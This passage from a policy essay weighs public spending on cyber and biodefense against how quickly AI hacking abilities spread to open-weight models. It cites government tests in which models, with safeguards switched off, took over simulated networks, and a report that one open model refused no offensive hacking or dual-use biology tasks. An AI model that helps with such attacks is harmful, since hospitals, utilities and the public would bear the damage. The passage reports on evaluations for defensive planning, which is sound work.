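France also set up a national institute for evaluating AI that January. It coordinates existing public laboratories and security agencies instead of employing a large staff. Viginum, the French agency that watches for foreign interference online, publishes open-source software for spotting networks of nearly identical posts. These are sensible public defenses, but France developed them separately from its support for Current AI.

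### The EU and Singapore

The EU funds both open models and defenses, sometimes from the same budget. Its Digital Europe program contributes €20.6 million to OpenEuroLLM, a €37.4 million project to build open models for European languages. The program also pays for the EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, which was established under a law on cyber emergencies and would respond to attacks by human hackers as well as those involving AI. In January 2025 the European Commission added a plan to improve security at hospitals, and in March a strategy for emergencies of all kinds.

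The EU's AI Act sets conditions on open models but doesn't require anyone to pay for defenses such as respirators or repairs to hospital software. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the required paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. The EU presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations. Open developers must then test for dangers and reduce them, like everyone else. This resembles the tiers that Özcan and colleagues propose.

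Singapore has a similar division on a smaller scale. In December 2023 the government announced S$70 million for language models suited to Southeast Asia, including SEA-LION, whose weights are free to download. In 2024 it opened a S$50 million center to develop tools that detect deepfakes and verify genuine content. A model that writes fluent Indonesian could help someone produce propaganda in that language, so the center's tools may help with a problem that the language models make slightly worse. But officials justified the model as a way to represent the region's languages and the center as a response to online harm in general.

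### Bargain or coincidence?

In the United States, problems with the defenses did not affect policy on open models, as they would have if the government had designed the two as a bargain. When the White House exempted American open models from its testing framework in August 2026, the DNA screening policy was a year overdue and the new cyber clearinghouse had no budget request of its own. The Action Plan did not require officials to reconsider the exemption for either reason.

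Screening had enough support without a political trade over open models. Hopkins attributes its momentum to bipartisan concern about national security, industry backing and biosecurity incidents, all of which would have existed if the White House had said nothing about open models. Officials may still have included biosecurity partly to reassure people who worried about openness, and a defender of the plan could reply that governments rarely write such trades into official documents.

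Keeping defensive programs separate from open-model policy can protect them from disputes about open models. If Congress had tied DNA screening to a deal on open weights, a quarrel over Chinese models in July could have stopped a biosecurity policy that hardly anyone opposed. But the separation also means that nobody has to explain how much defense is enough when a more capable open model appears. A government could keep the programs separate and still require that explanation. For example, CAISI could send each serious finding about an open model to the agency responsible for the relevant defense, and that agency would have to respond publicly with a plan and its cost.

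## How does defensive spending compare with investment in AI?

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, much of it for AI. Congress gave CISA, the American civilian cyber defense agency, $2.6 billion for the same year, about 0.35% as much. This ratio is weak evidence of how much defense a country needs. The government's estimate of what biodefense would cost and two years of cuts and proposed cuts at CISA are better evidence of underfunding.

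### What governments spend

Nobody publishes a total for American biodefense spending alone. Leader's Edge (2025), an insurance trade magazine, put the combined 2024 funding of the federal bodies involved at more than $20 billion. But its list includes the National Science Foundation, most of whose research has nothing to do with pathogens.

A narrower official figure is the $6.7 billion that four civilian health agencies received for medical countermeasures in the fiscal year ending September 2025, according to the *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) from ASPR, the health department's emergency preparedness office. Medical countermeasures are the drugs, vaccines and tests that doctors would use in an emergency, including a chemical or nuclear one. The figure excludes the military, whose chemical and biological defense program gets somewhat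 more than $1 billion a year.

Three programs come closest to pandemic defense. BARDA pays companies to develop countermeasures, Project BioShield buys products that have few other customers, and the Strategic National Stockpile stores supplies. Together they received $2.9 billion for 2026, based on figures in the Congressional Research Service's *Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*. President Trump had asked for $2.1 billion, and Congress gave all three programs slightly more than the year before.

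An agency can lose capability even when its budget is stable. In August 2025 the health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects managed by BARDA and worth nearly $500 million. Officials said the vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections and that the money would go to other kinds of vaccine. BARDA's budget rose the next year, even though the department had given up work on some of the fastest vaccines to design.

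President Biden's 2025 budget requested about $13 billion for cybersecurity across civilian agencies, much of it to protect the agencies' own systems. CISA's budget is the part that most directly helps everyone else, though it also covers physical security and emergency communications.

European figures are based on different definitions. Britain's 2023 Biological Security Strategy cited about £1.5 billion a year, including spending to protect animals and plants. The European Commission planned €6 billion over 2022–2027 for its health emergency authority, HERA.

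| Spending | Year | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical countermeasures | Fiscal 2025 | $6.7 billion | Research, approval and stockpiling at four civilian health agencies | ASPR |
| BARDA | Fiscal 2026 | $1.05 billion | Developing drugs, vaccines and tests | Congressional Research Service |
| Project BioShield | Fiscal 2026 | $850 million | Buying countermeasures with few other customers | Congressional Research Service |
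| Strategic National Stockpile | Fiscal 2026 | $1 billion | Storing and replacing supplies | Congressional Research Service |
| US civilian cybersecurity | Fiscal 2025 request | About $13 billion | All civilian agencies, including CISA | Biden's 2025 budget |
| CISA | Fiscal 2026 | $2.6 billion | Cyber and physical infrastructure, emergency communications | House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) |
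| UK biological security | Yearly, as of 2023 | About £1.5 billion | Human, animal and plant health | British government |
| EU health emergencies | 2022–2027 | €6 billion in all | HERA's programs | European Commission |
| Four technology companies | Calendar 2026 | Up to $740 billion | All capital spending | Fortune |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added up. BARDA, for example, is already part of the $6.7 billion.

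### The gap in biodefense

ASPR estimates that the four health agencies need $66.9 billion for countermeasures over fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If funding stayed at the level Trump requested for 2026, the agencies would fall $33.5 billion short. According to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare*, the whole shortfall comes in the last three years, when the agencies would need $53.5 billion and get $20 billion. BARDA's part of the funding would have to rise from $1.8 billion in 2026 to $13.7 billion in 2027.

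These estimates may be too high, because the agencies that would receive the money produced them without weighing other uses for it. The gap is also slightly overstated, because Congress gave BARDA, BioShield and the stockpile about $770 million more for 2026 than Trump had requested. Three years of that extra money would close about $2.3 billion of the gap. But even if the estimates were twice as high as they should be, the agencies would still be several billion dollars short.

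The House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases FY27 Labor, Health and Human Services, Education, and Related Agencies* (2026) announces a bill that would add $105 million for countermeasures in 2027, less than 1% of the increase that ASPR estimates is needed that year. R&D World reported that the bill would also cut ASPR's total budget by $44 million, mainly by taking $237 million from a program that prepares hospitals for emergencies. The country could then have more vaccine stockpiled but fewer hospitals ready to treat people who fall ill before the vaccine reaches them.

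### CISA's shrinking budget

In January 2026, congressional negotiators agreed on $2.6 billion for CISA, about $300 million less than the year before, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service*. The administration had wanted to cut about $500 million. The negotiators set aside $20 million for critical jobs because CISA had lost about a third of its staff.

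The money became law only on April 30, seven months into the fiscal year. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which also includes the immigration enforcement agency ICE, and Democrats had refused to fund ICE without reforms. As a result, the department was partly shut down for 76 days, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Spending Laws Finally Complete*. The delay to CISA's budget therefore does not show that anyone objected to cyber defense.

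Reports of the administration's 2027 budget plans for CISA conflict. AFCEA's *U.S. Administration Proposes $707 Million Cut in CISA Programs* describes a proposal that would also end election security work. Clark and Mannix (2026), in *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections*, warn that a cut of that size could mean 900 more layoffs. But the House Appropriations Committee lists a request of $2.49 billion, only $118 million below the 2026 budget. The $707 million and $118 million figures must count different things, and the committee's figure is the better guide to the agency's total budget.

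The committee itself proposed a deeper cut than the one in its table, to $2.35 billion, about 18% below CISA's 2025 budget. It described the savings as "strategic cuts" to work outside CISA's legal mission and added $31 million to fill critical vacancies. Greig (2026) reported in *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* that acting director Nick Andersen planned to hire 300 people after nearly 1,000 had left. Anthropic, by contrast, wants the agency to process at least ten times as many software flaws as it does now.

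Congress hasn't settled the 2027 budget. A stopgap law funds CISA until December 11, and Democrats won both chambers in November. Maggie Hassan, who is in line to lead the Senate's homeland security committee, says Congress needs to reverse the cuts (Starks, 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*). Her House counterpart, Bennie Thompson, wants to rebuild the staff quickly, extend cyber grants to states and towns, and give more help to water utilities.

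### What the ratio cannot show

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion in capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. At that rate, the four companies together spend the equivalent of CISA's annual budget every 31 hours.

But a government can't move that money to water utilities, because it belongs to companies that expect to earn it back. Some of it also pays for things like Amazon's warehouses. Companies also spend heavily on their own security. The research firm Gartner forecast that organizations worldwide would spend about $240 billion on information security in 2026, about 90 times CISA's budget. Security is lacking mostly among those who can't afford it, such as small towns and the volunteers who maintain free software.

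The need for defense depends on what attackers can do with the models they can get, not on the number of data centers. If the four companies built twice as many data centers, Americans would not need twice as many respirators, and a town's water plant would have the same pumps to protect. Attackers' abilities could change a lot with a single model release, or hardly at all during a year of heavy construction.

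It makes more sense to compare the price of a defense with the harm it could prevent than with investment in AI. Americans reported losing more than $20 billion to cyber-enabled fraud in 2025. A $30 million team that freezes stolen money would pay for itself by saving 0.15% of that. Hiring 1,000 engineers to help the country's water systems would cost about $150 million a year, less than the $253 million the House committee has proposed cutting from CISA for 2027.

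The ratio does help show whether a rich country could afford to spend more on defensive technologies. ASPR's shortfall averages about $11 billion a year from 2027 to 2029, or 1.5% of what four companies planned to invest in 2026, so a lack of national wealth is a poor explanation for the shortfall.

### Why defensive budgets lag

When a defense works, usually nothing happens, so politicians have little to claim credit for. If an engineer disconnects a pump from the internet, for example, nobody learns which attack that prevented. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparation. They estimated that each dollar of preparation saved about $15 in later damage. They studied natural disasters, so that estimate may not apply to cyberattacks or pandemics, but politicians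 there face much the same incentive to favor relief over preparation.

Funding therefore tends to rise after a crisis and fall later. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress raised funding for the hospital preparedness program to about $515 million a year. It later fell, and the pandemic, which killed more than a million Americans, did not permanently restore it. By 2026 it was $307 million, about a third of the earlier amount after inflation, and the House bill would cut it to about $70 million.

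Officials' concern about a threat doesn't guarantee funding for defenses against it, either. The House committee proposed its cut to CISA in June 2026, while officials in Washington were openly worried about AI models that could hack.

Narayanan and Kapoor offer another explanation in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, agencies to work together, and someone to get warnings and help to thousands of hospitals, schools and utilities. They think American government has become bad at this after decades of adding procedures and giving more people the power to block decisions. Restricting AI companies is easier because the president can often act alone and the companies bear most of the cost.

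In 2026, the Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models three days after their release, while a DNA screening policy that almost nobody opposed took 18 months to write. Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations sees a similar problem in ASPR's plan. He told CIDRAP that spreading responsibility among agencies with competing interests keeps the government from setting clear priorities. If Congress provides only part of the money, someone will have to choose between priorities such as influenza vaccines and new antibiotics.

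A failure of cooperation doesn't explain everything. The administration requested less money for CISA even though the agency already existed and had staff who knew the work. Some of that cut reflects a political fight over the agency's role in elections.

This explanation is also awkward for people who want resilience instead of restrictions, because relying on defenses alone is dangerous if the government is too disorganized to build them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the country should fix its ordinary policymaking, which it will need for every later technology too. They may be right, but an advocate of restrictions can reasonably ask what should protect people until then.

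### Large spending laws that leave out security

Governments could fund more cyber defense without creating new programs by requiring it in projects they already pay for. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Last Mile Cybersecurity* examined five American laws passed between 2020 and 2025, which together cost about $9.9 trillion, and found that they rarely included such requirements. The 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which put large sums into energy infrastructure, doesn't mention cybersecurity. The 2021 infrastructure law included $1 billion in cyber grants for states and towns, but outside the Energy Department, only one of its programs not specifically about cybersecurity required anyone to consider it.

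The $1.9 trillion pandemic relief law of 2021 mentions cybersecurity once, to give CISA money after the SolarWinds hack, which had become public three months earlier. This is another case of defensive funding following a crisis.

The institute attributes part of the problem to who bears the risk. A town that spends less on securing a new water plant has more money for pipes, and its residents won't notice the difference unless someone attacks the plant. Officials in Washington who run the grant program have little reason to object, because they want the plant finished.

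The institute proposes requiring grant recipients to spend at least 10% of their information technology money on security, roughly the share that companies spend. A town that received $5 million for a water plant and spent $400,000 of it on computers and control systems would have to put at least $40,000 of that toward protecting them. The rule is crude, since some projects need less than 10% and others far more, but it would spare small towns from writing elaborate risk assessments to justify the expense.

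A bigger weakness is that grants usually pay for construction, while security costs money every year. The $40,000 might buy good equipment and a year of monitoring software, then leave the town with a subscription it can't renew. The institute suggests requiring a project's future operator to show how it will pay for security over the project's lifetime. CrowdStrike, which sells such software, funded the research and would probably gain from the proposal. Its interests might have influenced the choice of remedy, but they don't affect the count of what the laws contain.

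### Does philanthropy fill the gap or excuse it?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is potentially the largest private source of money for these defenses. In March, Taylor (2026) said in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in four areas: life sciences, jobs, community programs and "AI resilience." AI resilience includes biosecurity, but also children's use of AI and the safety of AI models. A longer commitment of $25 billion covers both resilience and curing diseases. Taylor gave no separate sum for resilience in either case.

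The grants of more than $130 million that Zaremba described are a better guide to what defenders may get. They amount to about 5% of CISA's budget, and not all of the money is for defenses. Even the full $25 billion would not cover ASPR's estimated shortfall, and much of it will go to work on diseases such as Alzheimer's.

Private donors can still do some things better than governments. A foundation can pay for a trial of germ-killing light in ordinary schools this year, without waiting for Congress to approve funding. It can also accept that several of the ideas it funds will fail.

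A foundation can't easily pay for the same thing for 30 years. ASPR, the US health preparedness agency, expects the Strategic National Stockpile to take over buying as many as 11 more products by 2029 from BARDA, which funds their development. But ASPR says the stockpile's budget hasn't kept up with what it is supposed to hold. If nobody buys a product that has no commercial market, its maker may stop producing it, and the government loses what it spent on development. A foundation that paid for a new antiviral drug could lose its money in the same way.

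Politicians could use philanthropy as an excuse to cut public budgets, expecting donors to step in. That doesn't explain CISA's losses so far, since the administration proposed the first large cut in 2025, before the OpenAI Foundation had access to most of its money. But it could happen later, and the foundation has an unusual conflict of interest, because its wealth depends on the value of an AI company that would benefit if lawmakers felt less need to regulate. The foundation could reduce the risk of such cuts by making its grants conditional on a public commitment. For example, it could pay for the trial of germ-killing lights if a state first agreed to install and maintain them in its schools should they prevent enough infections.

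## Can defenses be funded before dangerous capabilities spread?

Governments can fund some defenses before a dangerous AI capability spreads, but mostly with money, contracts and staff they already have. Open-weight models have recently matched the hacking abilities of leading closed models within about four to seven months, while money from a new American grant program can take more than two years to reach a town. Defenses that take longer to put in place are still worth funding if they also work against later models.

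### How quickly capabilities spread

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model that did as well, and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes tests on 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it only matched a model almost seven months older. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. The true gap may be somewhat shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models. Through most of 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

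In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. The two groups used different tests, so this doesn't mean the gap had grown since July.

Open models look closer to the lead on general benchmarks. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) found that when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, it matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3 no open model had overtaken Kimi, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

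Other general estimates are slightly longer. In May, Epoch AI calculated that the lag had averaged four months since January, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities, since developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months where the questions were private and four to six where they were public. The range of four to seven months is the most useful for planning defenses against hacking because AISI tested hacking directly.

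AISI warns against applying its results to other abilities, such as biology. The nonprofit SaferAI tested both hacking and biology and found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two leading closed models on each, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks.

These estimates generally start from the day a company releases a closed model. Companies often have a model working privately before then, so a government that sees their internal test results has more time to prepare than estimated.

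### What happens after a capability first appears

A given capability also gets cheaper to use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could answer 75% of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

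The price falls fastest at the start, at a rate of about 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. That is bad for defenders, who are still preparing in those first months. The figures may overstate how quickly real work gets cheaper, though. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives an earlier estimate of 5- to 10-fold a year and cautions that small models trained on the answers of larger ones do unusually well on benchmarks. In AISI's hacking tests, which offer a more direct comparison, a long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models that GLM-5.2 roughly matched, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

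Models can also become more capable after their release without any change to their weights. Kapoor points out that programmers keep improving the surrounding software, which divides a job into steps, gives the model tools and lets it check its work and try again. People can use this better software with a model they downloaded a year ago. A government that tested an open-weight model at release would therefore need to test it again, and a ban on new open releases would not stop older models from improving.

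### Eight months of network tests

AISI's tests on simulated company networks show that the leading models are improving quickly. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* and later AISI work. The Decoder reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

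By December, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network in every run they completed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that the network's designers had not deliberately left a way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the designers had spent five months building the network and expected it to hold for some time, but the models succeeded on the first attempt. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

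AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A company with an alert security team would be harder to break into. But if open-weight models keep trailing by four to seven months, one could match this result in the first half of 2027. AISI cautions that its July estimate doesn't predict how soon open models will repeat the largest recent jumps. According to the September finding, a Zhipu model roughly matched Mythos Preview after five months, which suggests that at least one of those jumps did not take unusually long to copy.

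### How long a public program takes

American agencies normally send their budget requests to the White House in September, about 13 months before the fiscal year begins. The president is supposed to send a budget to Congress in February, and Congress to pass it by October 1. CISA's delayed funding for fiscal 2026 became law about 20 months after the normal deadline for requests.

Distributing the money takes longer still. In November 2021, Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, with $1 billion over four years. States could not apply until September 2022, and they had to form committees and write security plans. By August 2024, almost three years after the law passed, the government had provided about $172 million to 33 states and territories. In January 2026, congressional negotiators agreed to extend the program only through September 2026, Federal News Network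 reported. A town is unlikely to hire a security engineer with money that may stop in eight months.

A defense that doesn't exist yet also takes time to develop. The AI Cyber Challenge took two years from its announcement to its final, even though DARPA already had the money.

Installation is quicker but still slower than an attack. In 2024 the telecommunications company Verizon reported that organizations took about 55 days to repair half of the flaws attackers were already exploiting. Microsoft released a fix for a Windows flaw in March 2017, and 59 days later the WannaCry attack used that flaw and disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. AI leaves defenders even less time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

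The table compares the timeline for a capability's spread with the timeline for a new federal grant program. It assumes that an agency asks for the money on the day a closed model first shows the capability.

| Months | Spread of the capability | New grant program |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A few companies have it | An agency asks for money |
| 4–7 | An open-weight model matches it | The president sends a budget to Congress |
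| 12 | The same performance costs about a thirteenth as much | Congress is still deciding |
| 13–20 | Open-weight models have matched newer closed models too | The money becomes law |
| 23–30 | Attackers have had an open-weight version for at least 16 months | States can start applying |

This is a favorable case for the agency. If the capability appeared in October, just after the deadline for funding requests, the agency might have to wait 11 months to submit one.

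### Which defenses fit inside the gap

Seven months is enough time to use defenses that already exist. A hospital can install updates, copy its records to offline storage and disconnect machines that don't need the internet. A health agency with unspent money can order respirators from a factory that is already making them, though it probably couldn't fill a national stockpile that quickly. Replacing a water plant's control system, rewriting old software in a safer language and developing most vaccines would take far longer.

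A government is more likely to have a defense in place before a dangerous capability spreads if it already employs the people who provide it. Suppose a state has 20 engineers who can each secure one small water system a week. They could secure 500 systems in 25 weeks, before an open-weight model was likely to catch up. If the state had to win a federal grant before hiring them, they would not have visited any systems by then.

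A government can also start funding defenses before the closed model appears. AISI's April result was public five months before the report of a comparable open-weight model, and earlier models had already been improving on the same test. Officials could have used that trend to decide what to fund without knowing which company would make the next advance.

### Faster ways to pay

Giving defenders early access to AI models is the fastest method because it needs hardly any public money. After Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview, major organizations disclosed about 1,300 serious software flaws in June 2026. Emberson (2026) calculates in *Disclosed CVEs* that this was about 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The disclosures show that defenders used their head start, but they do not show whether small organizations installed the fixes.

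Developers of open-weight models can do the same before they publish the weights. In August, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Because nobody can recall published weights, this early access may be the only head start defenders get from the developer.

Flexible contracts can save months when a government has money but doesn't know which product will work. In April 2020, five days after Congress provided the funding, the National Institutes of Health opened a competition for faster COVID-19 tests. Reviewers considered applications as they arrived, gave promising teams enough money for a few weeks of work, and offered larger contracts to those that did well. By the end of July, the agency had committed about $249 million to seven companies. A cyber agency could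 use the same method to buy tools that test software updates for hospital equipment and stop paying for any tools that failed the first trial.

Congress acted quickly in 2020 because people were already dying. A standing emergency fund lets officials spend without waiting for a new vote. When the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in May 2018, the World Health Organization released $1 million from such a fund the same day. The outbreak ended in July after 54 cases. An experimental vaccine and local health workers did much to contain it, but the fund let the response start quickly.

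The conditions for releasing a fund's money matter as much as the fund's size. A World Bank pandemic fund paid out only after an outbreak had met a list of statistical conditions. It released about $196 million for COVID-19 in late April 2020, when the disease had already spread around the world. A fund for AI threats would be more useful if it could pay out when a government test finds a dangerous capability, since a test can come months before an attack.

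American officials can already draw on a cyber response fund when a serious incident has happened or is about to happen. Congress gave it $100 million over five years. By comparison, the spending deal of January 2026 included $26.4 billion for the Disaster Relief Fund, which mostly pays for damage from storms, floods and fires.

Advance purchase commitments work more slowly. The buyer promises to pay for a product if someone delivers it, which gives companies a reason to invest. In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, a major cause of pneumonia in children. The first children received vaccines under the program more than three years later, and by 2020 the program had reached about 150 million children. Companies were already developing these vaccines before the promise, so the commitment mainly helped get them made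 in large quantities for poor countries.

Such a promise limits what taxpayers can lose, but it can't guarantee a product. In 2004 the American government agreed to buy $877 million of a new anthrax vaccine from a small company, VaxGen, and cancelled the contract two years later when the company missed a deadline to start a trial. The government didn't have to pay for the missing doses, but it didn't get the vaccine. The payments Hedlin proposes for safer open-weight models would carry the same risk. Advance commitments may work better for products that manufacturers already know how to make, such as respirators, because the main uncertainty is whether anyone will buy them.

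Prizes are most useful when nobody knows how to solve a problem. In 2004 DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross about 140 miles of desert. The best entry traveled about seven miles, so DARPA paid nothing. It doubled the prize, and 19 months later five vehicles finished a similar course. A prize could speed up research on repairing old software, but it would do little for a school district that needs someone to install the repairs.

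A levy on AI companies would provide steady money without a budget fight every year. Oil companies pay a few cents a barrel into an American fund for oil spills, and the Coast Guard can draw up to $50 million a year from it without a new vote in Congress. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, the Coast Guard could use that money immediately, but the limit was too low for the spill, and Congress had to raise it in June.

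A levy of 0.1% on the capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned for 2026 would raise up to $740 million a year, more than a quarter of CISA's budget. Congress would have to pass the levy first, so it could not fund defenses in the next few months. It would fall mainly on the richest companies, unlike a charge on each released model, which would fall on universities and small developers that give their models away.

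### Defenses that don't have to chase each model

A defense against one model's attacks can be out of date before it is ready. If attackers got a better model every six months and a defense against each model took eight months to build, every defense would be ready two months after attackers had the next model. Manual controls for a water plant might take 30 months to install. They wouldn't help against attacks before then, but afterward the operators could keep the water running whichever model attackers had used to break into their computers.

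The attacks of late 2026 suggest that many general defenses still work. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, partly because capable open models had become so cheap. But it added that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An organization that had installed its updates and removed old passwords would have been much safer, even if it knew nothing about the latest models.

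In AISI's December test, the models got into a network that followed good security practice, which is a reason not to rely on those basic measures alone. Defenses designed for when an intruder does get in are therefore more likely to remain useful. Offline backups limit what an intruder can destroy, and a security team that notices unusual activity can cut off access before the damage spreads. These defenses also take the most staff, so a government that wanted them in 2028 would need to start hiring and training well before then.

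### If the gap closes faster than governments can act

A pessimist can argue that even these defenses will come too late. Dave Chismon, a senior technology official at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more from AI because they can use it more freely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that Chismon began his argument with security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker can let an AI agent try something risky on a stranger's network, but a hospital can't let one change its own systems overnight if a mistake might switch off a patient's monitor.

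NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns of AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure within two years, or by late 2028. If a US agency had requested a new grant program in September 2026, it would get the money in October 2027 if Congress passed the budget on time, or around May 2028 with delays like those of fiscal 2026. At the pace of the earlier cyber grants, states could then apply between August 2028 and March 2029, so most of the equipment would arrive too late to stop the predicted attacks.

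The damage so far has been smaller than these warnings might suggest. Edelman compares polls from June and September 2026 in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents* and finds no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. The polls came before most of the rise the NCSC reported, and the respondents were individuals, who may not know about an attack on their employer or hospital. The polls are therefore weak evidence about 2027, but they show that hacking models can improve for several months without causing an immediate wave of harm.

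Defenders are also getting faster at some of their work. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC head Richard Horne notes that developers of Linux, the free operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed over a thousand flaws in its core in one month. Horne still expects many more attacks because organizations have tolerated old weaknesses for so long. Public money can help with this now by paying people to install fixes that already exist.

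The pessimist is right that a new program can't deliver defenses in the four to seven months before dangerous capabilities spread. That is a reason to fund permanent teams and emergency money in advance. A restriction would also be more useful if those teams were already in place. Three extra months would make almost no difference to a grant program that needs 30 months, but they would let the state with 20 engineers secure another 260 water systems before attackers could download the model.
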